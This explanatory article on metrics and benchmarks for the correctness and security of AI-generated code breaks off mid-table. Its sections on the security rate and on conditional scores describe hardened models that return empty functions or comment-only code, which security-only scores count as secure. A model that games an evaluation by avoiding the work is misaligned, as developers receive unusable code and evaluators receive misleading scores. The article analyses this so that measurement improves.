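# Measuring whether AI-generated code is both correct and secure

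## How generated code is tested for correctness and for security

Secure code generation is the task of getting a language model to write programs that do what the user asked and that an attacker cannot abuse. These requirements are separate, since a working program can still be unsafe and a program that does nothing contains no vulnerability. Researchers have proposed many hardening methods, which change a model, its prompt or its surrounding workflow to make its code more secure. Their papers often report large gains, but how meaningful those gains are depends on how the researchers scored the code.

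The concern here is accidental security flaws, where a developer asks for something harmless, such as a page that shows a user's picture, and the model returns insecure code. Requests for malware and models deliberately trained to insert flaws are separate problems. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, ran an early large test for accidental flaws on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

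### One function in three versions

Suppose a website keeps its public files in a folder called `/safe`, and a visitor types the name of the file to read. A model might write this:

```python
def read_file(name):
    path = os.path.join("/safe", name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function works, but it is open to path traversal, a weakness that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. Two dots in a path stand for the parent folder, so a visitor who types `../etc/passwd` receives the server's list of user accounts. Typing `/etc/passwd` has the same effect, because `os.path.join` drops the first folder when the second part is an absolute path. This mistake is common. When Pearce and colleagues had Copilot write C code to open a user-named file from a safe folder, 17 of its 18 valid completions were vulnerable.

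A second version works out where the path really leads, and refuses anything outside the folder:

```python
def read_file(name):
    base = os.path.realpath("/safe")
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if not path.startswith(base + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("outside the permitted folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

Without the separator that `os.sep` adds to the folder name, the check would also let through files from a neighbouring folder called `/safe_old`, whose name begins with the same letters. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, the help page for a scanner rule on this weakness, leaves the separator out of the example it labels as good.

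The third version is shorter:

```python
def read_file(name):
    pass
```

In Python, `pass` means "do nothing". No attacker can get a file out of this function, and neither can anybody else.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) show a case where a model's solution to a file-handling task passed every functional test but had path-traversal flaws on three lines. After they applied a hardening method, the model's new answer contained only the import lines and a function declaration with no body.

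### Naming the weakness

Path traversal is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The list is a tree with four levels, from most general to most specific: "pillar", "class", "base" and "variant". CWE-22 is a base-level entry. Its parent is a class for names that a program resolves wrongly, and it has separate child entries for paths that use `../` and for absolute paths.

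One bug can match several entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). For example, Pearce and colleagues match five CWE entries to a few lines of C that take the number of items for a shopping list as input and reserve memory for that many items without checking the number.

Benchmark designers use the list to organise their tasks. They usually write each task so that solutions could easily contain one particular weakness, and many then check only for that one. Code that lacks that weakness counts as secure, even if it has others. Pearce and colleagues checked this way, although they note that a badly written login function might both allow database injection and protect its passwords poorly.

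### Functional tests

A functional test runs the code and checks that it does what the task asks. For `read_file`, a tester could put a file with known text into `/safe`, call the function with that file's name, and check that it returns the same text. The first two versions would pass and the empty one would fail.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known benchmark of this type. It has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function header, a description and an average of 7.7 tests. Earlier work had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference answer. Chen and colleagues showed that resemblance is a poor measure of correctness, because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones.

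"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a problem's functional tests, averaged over the problems. The score depends heavily on k. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

Functional tests can miss both bugs and vulnerabilities. They cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, pass@k fell by up to 28.9%. Ordinary inputs also do not expose most vulnerabilities, because vulnerable code works as expected until someone misuses it. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) deliberately tests correctness and security separately. Its functional test for code that returns a requested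 image accepts either of two library calls, one of them unsafe, and a separate security check distinguishes between them.

### Ways of checking security

A static analyzer inspects code without running it. Bandit, a free analyzer for Python, matches patterns in the program's syntax, such as a call to a function with a known dangerous name. Bandit's *Test Plugins* lists a check for unsafe unpacking of archives but none for a visitor's text passed to `open()`, so Bandit gives no warning about the first version of `read_file`. GitHub's analyzer CodeQL follows data through the program. Its path-traversal rule flags user input that reaches a file operation without a proper check. It catches the first version if it also has the web code that passes the visitor's text to the function, but a grader with only a fragment of the program may lack that code.

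Analyzers are easy to run, give repeatable results, and don't need a new test for every task. Their weakness is that programmers can make the same mistake in many ways. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) showed that a CodeQL rule about checking web addresses caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed from them only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

Peng and colleagues preferred security tests, which run the code and check whether a specific weakness can be triggered. For `read_file`, a tester would put a secret file outside `/safe`, request it using `../` in the path, and check whether the function returns its contents. For other weaknesses, they set a time limit to detect programs that an attacker can stall, and compiled C code with a tool that reports illegal memory access. The results depend on what the code does when it runs, so the programmer's style does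 not affect them.

Someone has to write each attack, though, and the test covers only those attacks. For example, a version of `read_file` that deletes every `../` from the name it receives would stop a simple attack. But as MITRE points out, deleting `../` from `.../...//` leaves `../` behind. A tester who never tries that string would pass the vulnerable program.

Applied to the three versions, the automatic checks come out as follows. The CodeQL column assumes that the analyzer has the surrounding web code.

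| Version of `read_file` | Functional test | Security test with `../` | CodeQL's path rule | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, open to traversal | Pass | Fail | Warning | No warning |
| Works, checks the path | Pass | Pass | No warning | No warning |
| Empty body | Fail | Pass | No warning | No warning |

Only the functional test separates the empty function from the good one.

Some researchers ask another language model to read the code and decide whether it is secure. *GoodVibe* (2026) argues that this is more practical because analyzers need the context of a whole project, while attacks need runnable programs and concrete inputs that are impractical to build at scale. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) used a model judge partly because several of the methods it compared used analyzers to guide the code-writing model, so scoring the results with the same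 analyzers would have been circular.

A judge can recognise flaws that no rule describes, but it can also report flaws that don't exist. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists systematic bias and flaws that show only at runtime among the risks of its own judge. Human reviewers don't provide a firm standard for checking judges either. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on 33, mainly because one was much stricter than the other. Manual review is also slow, so *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) used analyzers instead of people or judges, though it acknowledges that any single tool has its own bias. Studies can also combine approaches. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used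 a trained judge on some tasks and, on others, ran whole projects and attacked them with real exploits.

### The security rate

The simplest security score is the security rate, the share of a model's outputs in which a checker finds no vulnerabilities, whether or not the code works. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, calculated it using a method that later papers copied. They drew 25 completions for each task, removed duplicates and anything that did not compile or parse, ran a CodeQL query for the relevant weakness, and reported the secure share of what remained.

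Fu and colleagues raise two objections to the security rate. First, dropping duplicates can distort it. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, its security rate is 50%, although a developer who asks once has a one-in-ten chance of getting the secure program. Second, and more seriously, the rate can count output that contains no code as a success. When they asked a model hardened with He and Vechev's method to write a function that checks whether a web address responds, it wrote only comments describing what the code should do.

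Researchers have scored several types of hardening methods this way or with stricter measures. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of secure code, often paired with insecure ones. Learned prefixes leave the model's weights unchanged and place a short trained sequence of vectors before the prompt. Constrained decoding changes how tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, are chosen, to favour safe constructions and block unsafe ones. Prompting adds security instructions to the request. Retrieval uses a search system to find relevant advice or secure examples and inserts them into the prompt. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. A repair loop checks the finished code with an analyzer or a test, then gives the model the results and another attempt.

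### Why security and correctness came from different tasks

For years, the available test sets prevented most hardening papers from reporting how many of the secure programs also worked.

HumanEval and similar benchmarks contain puzzles, such as summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Code for this problem opens no files and queries no databases, so it has almost no room for security flaws. Dai and colleagues note that models reach a security rate of nearly 100% on such tasks.

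The security prompts had the opposite gap. Pearce and colleagues wrote them so that a naive working answer could easily contain a weakness, and they stated that they did not check correctness. If a prompt asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot updated the record instead, this did not affect the security rating. They also gave incomplete code the benefit of the doubt. Both choices made sense because they wanted to avoid exaggerating how often Copilot writes vulnerable code. But when the prompts are used to measure how much a hardening method improves security, unfinished and irrelevant code counts towards the improvement.

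Adding tests afterwards took work. One prompt asked for code to "unsubscribe" an email address without saying what that involved. Fu and colleagues had to specify that the code should delete the address from a table, and to switch to database software that a test can set up from a local file.

He and Vechev measured security and correctness on separate sets of tasks. For security, they used scenarios adapted from Pearce and colleagues, where their learned prefixes raised the security rate of CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 59.1% to 92.3%. For correctness, they used HumanEval, where pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, and they concluded that the method preserved the model's abilities. Some of the security gain was clearly real. On a task much like `read_file`, the model without the prefixes often joined the paths naively, while the model with them almost always called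 a library function that rejects paths outside the folder. But the scenarios had no functional tests, so the 92.3% doesn't measure how many of the secure programs worked correctly.

Single-axis reporting, in which a paper measures security alone or measures security and correctness on different sets of tasks, became the normal practice. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) presented SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method that reached a security rate of about 90% on 60 scenarios. To show that the model had stayed useful, the paper relied on HumanEval, a similar set of basic Python problems called MBPP, and two question-answering benchmarks that involve no programming. On that basis, it described a "security-for-free advantage". A later fine-tuning paper, *Secure-Instruct* (2025), is a mixed case. It also measured correctness on HumanEval and MBPP, but one of its security benchmarks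 was Peng and colleagues' CWEval, which has functional and security tests for the same tasks.

Peng and colleagues describe a failure that can go unnoticed when correctness and security are scored on separate sets of tasks. A model might learn to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether while still solving puzzles. It would then write correct list-summing functions and an empty `read_file`, and score high on both benchmarks.

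## The mathematics of joint scores

A joint score counts a program only if it passes both the correctness and security checks. An empty `read_file` function doesn't count because it is safe but doesn't work. Most joint scores adapt pass@k, the usual score for correctness. The calculations below assume that the test and analyzer results are correct, but any errors in them carry through to every score.

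### From pass@k to secure-pass@k

Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n samples for each task, where n is larger than k (200 in their experiments). They count the c samples that work and calculate how often a random selection of k samples would include at least one that works. A more direct way to measure pass@5 is to sample only five programs for each task and check whether any of them works, but they point out that this can give very noisy results.

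It is easier to count the handfuls that fail. Write choose(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. A handful fails only if all k programs come from the n − c broken ones, and there are choose(n − c, k) handfuls like that. Dividing gives the chance of failure, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of success:

```
pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k) ]
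```

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three of them work. At k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the share that work. At k = 5 there are 252 possible sets of five programs, and 21 of them contain only broken programs, so the score is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Drawing the programs one at a time gives the same answer, since the chance that all five are broken is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083. If fewer than k of the programs are broken, every set of k contains a working one and the score is 1.

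Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate and calculating 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which is 0.832, gives a biased estimate of pass@5. If the true rate were 0.30, the true pass@5 would be 0.832, but the number of working programs would vary from one batch of ten to the next. Unlucky batches would lower the estimate more than lucky ones would raise it, so over many batches it would average only 0.76. The formula with choose(n, k) would average 0.832.

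To get a joint score, Fu and colleagues changed only what the formula counts. In place of c they put sp, the number of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check:

```
secure-pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − choose(n − sp, k) / choose(n, k) ]
```

If six of ten programs work and three of those six are also secure, pass@1 is 0.60 and secure-pass@1 is 0.30. At k = 5, pass@k is 1 and secure-pass@k is 0.917. Unlike the security rate, secure-pass@k includes duplicates and programs that do not compile, so it reflects what a developer would receive.

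Other papers use the same score under different names. Peng and colleagues, for example, call it func-sec@k. However, *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) uses "func-sec@k" for a different score, the share of working programs that are vulnerable. Lower values of that score are better, and its formula does not include k.

### Rankings that change with k

The choice of k can determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose each model writes ten programs for each of two tasks, and a program succeeds if it both works and is secure. Model A succeeds every time on one task and never on the other. Model B succeeds three times out of ten on each task.

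| | Good programs on each task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.917 |

Model A is better for a developer who asks once, but Model B scores higher once k reaches 2. Extra attempts don't raise Model A's score, because it always succeeds on one task and never on the other. A large k therefore favors a model that can succeed on many tasks, even if it rarely does so on any one of them.

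Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and found that higher temperatures suit larger values of k because they produce more varied programs. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both k = 1 and k = 50. The paper uses k = 1 to represent the single completion a developer typically accepts, and k = 50 to show whether a model can produce a good solution at all.

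The benefit of a high score at large k depends on who picks the program. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of the k samples. A developer with good functional tests can pick out a correct program. For secure-pass@k, the developer must also recognise which program is secure, and Peng and colleagues built their benchmark around users who know little about vulnerabilities. An automated pipeline with strong security tests could make use of many samples, but someone relying on a coding assistant's first answer could not.

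Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, also doubt that k = 10 is much use to a practitioner who needs code in real time. In their tests, a comment about security at the top of the file lowered the joint score of CodeLlama, an open coding model, at k = 1 and raised it at k = 10. The gain at k = 10 means that the good programs were spread over more tasks. The researchers attribute such results to the high quality of the few programs that passed, but the formula counts each good program once, however good it is.

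### Security among the programs that work

Researchers often want to know how secure a model's working code is, apart from how often the code works. They can calculate this by subtracting or by dividing.

Santos de Moura and colleagues, following an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, define the functionality-security gap as pass@k minus secure-pass@k. At k = 1, the gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. At k = 50, it is the expected share of tasks where fifty samples include a working program but none that is also secure. The gap at k = 1 and the gap at k = 50 can change independently. In three of the seven model families they studied, the gap at k = 50 widened in the middle generation with no corresponding change at k = 1, which suggests that those models had stopped producing any secure solutions to some tasks.

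The gap between correctness and the joint rate can stay the same while a model gets much better. If correctness rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the joint rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the gap is 0.20 both times. A model that never writes working code has a gap of zero. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore report the gap with both scores.

Fu and colleagues divide. Their conditional security score, written secure@k-pass, considers only the programs that pass the functional tests. If n_p programs work and sp of them are also secure, then:

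```
secure@k-pass = average over tasks of [ 1 − choose(n_p − sp, k) / choose(n_p, k) ]
```

At k = 1 the score for a task is sp / n_p, the share of working programs that are secure.

The conditional score, which is the share of working programs that are secure, can rise even when hardening leaves a model producing fewer programs that are both working and secure. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before hardening, writes ten programs for a task. Eight work, and four of those are secure. After hardening, only two of ten work, and both are secure. The conditional score has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, while the joint rate, which is the share of all programs that are both working and secure, has halved from 0.4 to 0.2. The method need not have fixed any vulnerabilities, since breaking the four vulnerable programs and two of the secure ones would produce the same figures.

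Statisticians call this a selection effect. Hardening changes which programs the conditional score counts, so the scores before and after hardening cover different sets of programs. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents a hardening method, sensibly uses the conditional score as a diagnostic and secure-pass@k as its main measure. It also treats a high conditional score on weakness types absent from the model's training as a strong sign of general security reasoning. That inference is reliable only if the hardened model still solves roughly the same tasks as before.

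The score is undefined for a task where no program works, because the formula divides zero by zero. At k = 5 the formula also fails when one to four programs work, since nobody can draw five programs from so few. Fu and colleagues assign a score of 0 when nothing works, which treats a model that wrote no working programs like one whose working programs were all vulnerable. Under this rule, a task whose only working program is secure scores 1, but it would score 0 if that program failed.

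Santos de Moura and colleagues pool the working programs from a group of tasks, such as all those for one weakness type, and calculate what share is vulnerable, rather than averaging over tasks. The share is undefined only if the whole group has no working programs.

These conventions can give very different answers. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of three tasks:

| Task | Working | Working and secure | Conditional score |
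|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Counting the third task as 0 gives an average of 0.25. Leaving that task out gives 0.375, and pooling the programs gives 6/10 = 0.60. The joint rate is 6/30 = 0.20 in all three cases. Differences this large occur in published results. For a CodeLlama model hardened with the fine-tuning method SafeCoder, Wendlinger and colleagues report a conditional score of about 45%, while dividing their joint rate by their correctness rate gives about 73%.

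### Partial credit

Secure-pass@k gives no credit to a program that fails even one functional test. Dai and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive because a model's code often does most of the task and lacks only a few simple lines, which a developer could easily add. Strict scores can also be so low on hard tasks that they barely separate one method from another. On one test set that Dai and colleagues used, GPT-4o passed all the functional tests on fewer than 9% of tasks.

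Their alternative, SAFE@k, still gives nothing to insecure code but gives secure code partial credit. If p is the share of functional tests that a program passes, then:

```
SAFE@k = (1/k) × sum over k programs of [ secure × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1) ]
```

Here "secure" is 1 if the checker finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The weight runs from 0 when no tests pass to 1 when they all do. It rises faster as more tests pass, so a secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38, compared with 0.50 under a linear weight. With five tests, passing the first adds 0.13 and passing the last adds 0.29. Dai and colleagues chose this curve to favour code that comes close to passing every test.

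SAFE@k is an average over k programs, whereas secure-pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs succeeds. Increasing k therefore does not in itself raise SAFE@k. If three of ten programs are perfect and the other seven are vulnerable, the expected SAFE@5 is 0.30, while secure-pass@5 is 0.917.

Strict and partial scores can rank methods differently. Dai and colleagues found that constrained decoding beat PromSec, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, on CodeLlama's strict score, but PromSec scored higher on SAFE@1. They took this as a sign that PromSec's programs were secure and close to meeting the task's requirements.

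But unfinished code can be secure because it is unfinished. A version of `read_file` could validate its input and handle errors correctly but never open a file. The few missing lines are the dangerous ones, and a developer who adds them may also add the vulnerability. Even an empty function can score above zero. If one of four tests checks that `read_file` returns nothing when the file does not exist, the version containing only `pass` satisfies that test and gets a SAFE score of 0.17.

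Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, make the strict joint rate their main measure because it suits judging whether code is fit to deploy. They report SAFE@1 as a secondary check, and note that they did not measure how much work it takes to complete partly working code. They also found that SAFE@1 often gave the same result as the strict score, because many of their tasks had only one hidden functional test, so a program could not pass some tests and fail others.

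Chen and colleagues had already avoided using the share of tests passed to measure correctness. They noted that the paper introducing APPS, another programming benchmark, reported it only to reduce noise, because so few programs passed every test. SAFE@k can reasonably be used the same way, to show changes on tasks where nearly every strict score is zero, but a gain on SAFE@k alone does not show that a method produces more usable programs.

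### Why multiplying the two rates can mislead

Some papers calculate a product score by multiplying the correctness rate, C, by the security rate, S. If 70% of programs work and 60% are secure, the product is 42%. This equals the share of programs that are both correct and secure only if correctness and security are statistically independent.

The true joint rate is the correctness rate multiplied by the share of *working* programs that are secure, while the product score multiplies the correctness rate by the share of *all* programs that are secure. The two are equal only if correctness and security are statistically independent, meaning that working programs are secure as often as programs in general.

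There are good reasons to expect correctness and security to be dependent. Empty functions are secure but broken, so a method that produces many of them makes the two negatively correlated, and the product of their rates overestimates the joint rate. A model that is good at a task may get both the function and the safeguards right, which makes the product too low. Variation between tasks can also make it too low. Suppose correctness and security are independent within each task, with both rates at 90% on an easy task and 10% on a hard one. The joint rates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Correctness and security each average 50%, so multiplying the averages gives only 25%.

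Without counting the programs that pass both checks, C and S can only set limits on the joint rate. The upper limit is the smaller of the two rates, because every program that passes both checks must pass each one. For the lower limit, count the failures. At most 1 − C of the programs are broken and 1 − S are insecure. Even if no program has both faults, this leaves at least 1 − (1 − C) − (1 − S), or C + S − 1, that pass both. A share cannot be negative, so:

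```
max(0, C + S − 1)  ≤  joint rate  ≤  min(C, S)
```

With C at 70% and S at 60%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The table shows how 100 programs would divide in each case.

| | Lowest joint rate | Independence | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and secure | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Works but vulnerable | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Secure but broken | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 0 | 12 | 30 |

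Anyone who sees only the two rates cannot tell these cases apart, even though the number of working programs with a security hole varies from 10 to 40. The limits on the joint rate are tighter when both rates are high. If both are 90%, the joint rate must be between 80% and 90%, but if both are 50%, it could be anything from 0% to 50%.

Both extremes occur in real data. Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without the tests in its prompt. The product of its correctness and security rates was 82.6% in both cases, but the joint rate was 89.1% without the tests, at the upper limit, and 81.8% with them, at the lower limit.

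The limits apply only if C and S are measured on the same programs. A correctness rate from HumanEval and a security rate from separate security prompts give no information about how many programs are both correct and secure. The limits also don't apply to pass@1 paired with He and Vechev's security rate, which excludes some of the programs that pass@1 counts.

### One good program or two half-good ones

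When k is greater than 1, a set of samples can contain a working program and a secure program without containing one that is both. Suppose a model answers the `read_file` request ten times. One version works but allows path traversal, and the other nine are empty functions. The set passes the correctness check because of the first version and the security check because of the empty functions, but the developer can't use any of the ten.

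*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, which introduces a prompting method called BRACE, reports three figures for ten samples per task on Peng and colleagues' benchmark: the share of tasks with at least one working program, the share with at least one secure program, and the share where a single program is both. For Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, these were 62.2%, 38.7% and 30.3% without security guidance. The benchmark has 119 tasks, so on ten of them the model wrote at least one secure program but never one that was also correct. The percentages do not show how many of those ten tasks also had a working but insecure program. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the last two figures were both 71.4%, so every task with a secure program had one that was also correct.

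For figures of this kind, the lower limit from the previous section fails and only the upper limit holds. If every task has one program that works but is vulnerable and another that is secure but broken, both rates are 100%. The formula C + S − 1 then gives a lower limit of 100%, although the joint rate is 0%.

These figures are also noisier than necessary. The paper used ten samples per task and set k to 10, so each task scores either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues designed their formula for use with more than k samples per task, which reduces this noise.

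### How a joint score can rise while security falls

Wendlinger and colleagues recommend that researchers optimise for secure-pass@k. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) also uses it as the main measure, because it penalises both vulnerable working code and secure code that does not work. It penalises them equally, although their consequences differ. Peng and colleagues observe that developers can easily spot and discard broken code, while vulnerabilities in working code often go unnoticed.

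Suppose a method changes how a model's programs divide up, out of every 100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works and secure | 40 | 50 |
| Works but vulnerable | 10 | 40 |
| Secure but broken | 40 | 5 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 10 | 5 |

The joint rate has risen from 40% to 50%, which would look like progress on a leaderboard, but the security rate has fallen from 80% to 55%. The method has mainly made the model better at writing programs that work. Developers who use every working program would now ship four times as many vulnerable programs as before, and 25% more secure ones.

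A lower security rate isn't always worse, because the rate also counts broken programs that nobody would use. Liang and colleagues compared three ways of giving a Qwen model feedback from failed tests. All three had a correctness rate of 87.3% and a joint rate of 78.2%, but their security rates ranged from 83.6% to 90.9%. With each method, therefore, 9.1% of programs worked but were vulnerable, and the differences in security rate came entirely from programs that did not work.

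A paper that reports a joint rate, J, should therefore also report the correctness rate and the security rate for the same programs at k = 1. Together these figures recover the whole four-way division:

```
works and secure       = J
works but vulnerable   = C − J
secure but broken      = S − J
broken and vulnerable  = 1 − C − S + J
```

Calculating how many programs are correct only, secure only, both or neither requires all three scores: correctness, security and joint. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports all three at k = 1, and also the joint score at k = 5. Its main result is the joint score, and it uses the other two to show whether correctness fell when security improved.

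Readers need the same figures for the base model, in percentage points. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports improvements as a percentage of the baseline score, so a rise in the joint rate from 10% to 15% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both appear as a 50% improvement.

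## What joint benchmarks find in unmodified models and coding agents

Since 2024, researchers have published several benchmarks with functional tests and security checks for the same tasks, and the same model can get very different scores on them. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, compare the joint scores of three models, none of them with a hardening method:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 nano |
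|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 29.4% | 55.5% | 58.8% |
| BaxBench | 0.5% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| DualGauge | 2.2% | 4.5% | 10.2% |

The models rank in the same order on each benchmark, but GPT-5 nano scores almost six times as high on CWEval as on DualGauge. The gap comes from differences in how the benchmarks set and grade their tasks.

### One CWEval task from specification to verdict

CWEval, Peng and colleagues' benchmark, has 119 tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 CWE entries. One task is to write a function that handles a redirect to a user-supplied web address. If the function accepts any address, a scammer can send people a link to a trusted site that redirects them to a fake one.

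The specification describes what the function should do and gives its inputs and outputs. It states that the address comes from a user, because otherwise there would be nothing to defend against. But Peng and colleagues never ask for secure code, and they avoid words such as "safe" even in variable names. They also tried the specifications on common models and rewrote any unclear wording, so that few functional tests would fail because of a misunderstood request.

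Suppose the site allows redirects only to `example.com` and its subdomains. A functional test could check that the function accepts `https://shop.example.com/cart`, and a security test could check that it rejects `https://notexample.com`. A function that only checks whether the host name ends in `example.com` would pass the functional test but fail the security test. A function that accepts only `example.com` itself and host names ending in `.example.com` would pass both.

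Each task also includes a secure and an insecure reference solution, which Peng and colleagues use to check the tests. The secure solution must pass every test. The insecure one must pass every functional test but fail at least one security test, which confirms that a developer could accept the vulnerable program without noticing a problem. A model's program counts towards the joint score only if it passes all the functional and security tests.

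In the original experiments, with models from 2024, GPT-4o did best on the first attempt. About 81% of its programs worked, and 50% were also secure. The more recent Qwen3.6-27B reached 71.4% in the BRACE experiments, but those allowed ten attempts per task, so the figure is not comparable.

### Larger collections and company code

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so *SECODEPLT* (2024) expands about 1,600 human-checked examples in Python, C, C++ and Java into a benchmark, SeCodePLT, with more than 5,900 samples across 44 CWE entries. A language model creates new versions by rewording the descriptions and renaming variables and functions. An automatic check keeps a new version only if the vulnerable and patched code both still work and only the patched code passes the security tests. The rewording makes it harder for a model to reproduce a memorised answer. However, one example can produce up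 to ten samples, so the benchmark has far fewer than 5,900 independent tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did best of the six models tested on SeCodePLT in 2025, but more than half of their C and C++ programs and around 40% of their Java programs did not work, which means much of their difficulty in those languages was unrelated to security. SeCodePLT also tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets the model run commands, edit files and revise its work over many steps. On 153 Python tasks, Cursor passed an average of 52.8% of the security tests that run the code, and 67.4% when the prompt described the danger.

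*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 98 cases built from vulnerabilities in the internal code of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Models are less likely to have seen this code in training. The cases cover 22 CWE entries and five languages, although 53 of the 98 are in Java. Each case supplies a complete project and comes in four versions, in which the model either writes a missing function or repairs a vulnerable one, with or without a hint about security.

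The functional tests run first. If the code fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again up to three times. Only working code goes on to the security tests. Some flaws, such as weak encryption or passwords written into the code, are hard to detect by running the program, so a panel of language models votes on whether the code contains them.

One repair task shows why the number of attacks matters. A function written in Go measures the delay to another computer by building a `ping` command and passing it to the system's command shell. The security tests supply host names with extra commands hidden in them and check whether those commands create a file. The vulnerable function puts the host name in single quotes, so the shell treats semicolons, pipes and backticks as ordinary text. A benchmark that tried only a semicolon would therefore have passed the function as secure,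 even though a host name that contains its own single quote can break out of the quotes and run a command.

The functional tests for the same task are weaker. They check that `ping` ran and that the reported delay is neither negative nor too high, so a function that ran `ping` and always returned zero would pass.

SecCodeBench-V2 also weights its results, counting a critical vulnerability four times as much as a medium one and a high-severity vulnerability twice as much. The benchmark has 34 critical, 49 high and 15 medium cases, so the critical ones carry 55% of the weight. A model that solved every case except the critical ones would score 65% without severity weights and 45% with them. Writing and repairing code without a hint each make up 40% of the overall score, and the two versions with hints make up 10% each.

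This score is not the share of a model's new programs that are correct and secure, because half of it comes from repairs and the model may have had help from error messages. The technical report gives no model scores. The *SecCodeBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects results, lists only Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 68.3%, and does not give the benchmark version.

### Attacking whole web applications

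*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, with each of 14 software frameworks in six languages.

One BaxBench application is a calculator that receives an expression such as `3 + 4 - 2` and returns the answer. The easiest solution in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs it as code. This works for arithmetic, but it lets an attacker run any program on the server. BaxBench tests the finished application with ordinary sums and with attacks, including an expression so large that calculating it would stall the server.

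Security experts wrote the attacks, which cover an average of 3.3 CWE entries per application. Most attacks use only the application's public interface, so they work whatever language or framework the model used. Others inspect files the application leaves behind, for example for badly protected passwords. If any attack succeeds, the application counts as insecure.

Vero and colleagues ran a commercial static analyzer, Snyk Code, on 237 working programs written by OpenAI's o1 to see what BaxBench's attacks might miss. Snyk missed 64 programs that the attacks had broken. It flagged 25 that had survived the attacks, and seven of those warnings identified real vulnerabilities. BaxBench therefore somewhat overstates how many programs are secure, but by much less than Snyk would.

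In early 2025, o1 had the highest correctness rate, at 62%, but came fourth on the joint score, with 31%. The highest joint score was 37%, from o3-mini, which had a correctness rate of 61%. Correctness has since risen a little: Wizwand's *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench*, another collection of results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.8% and GPT-5 at 67.1% in December 2025, but has no security scores for them.

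Vero and colleagues also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside OpenHands, an open coding agent, on 351 of the tasks. They tried a prompt that did not mention security, one with a general security reminder, and one that listed the likely vulnerabilities.

| Prompt | Correct, model alone | Correct, agent | Correct and secure, model alone | Correct and secure, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
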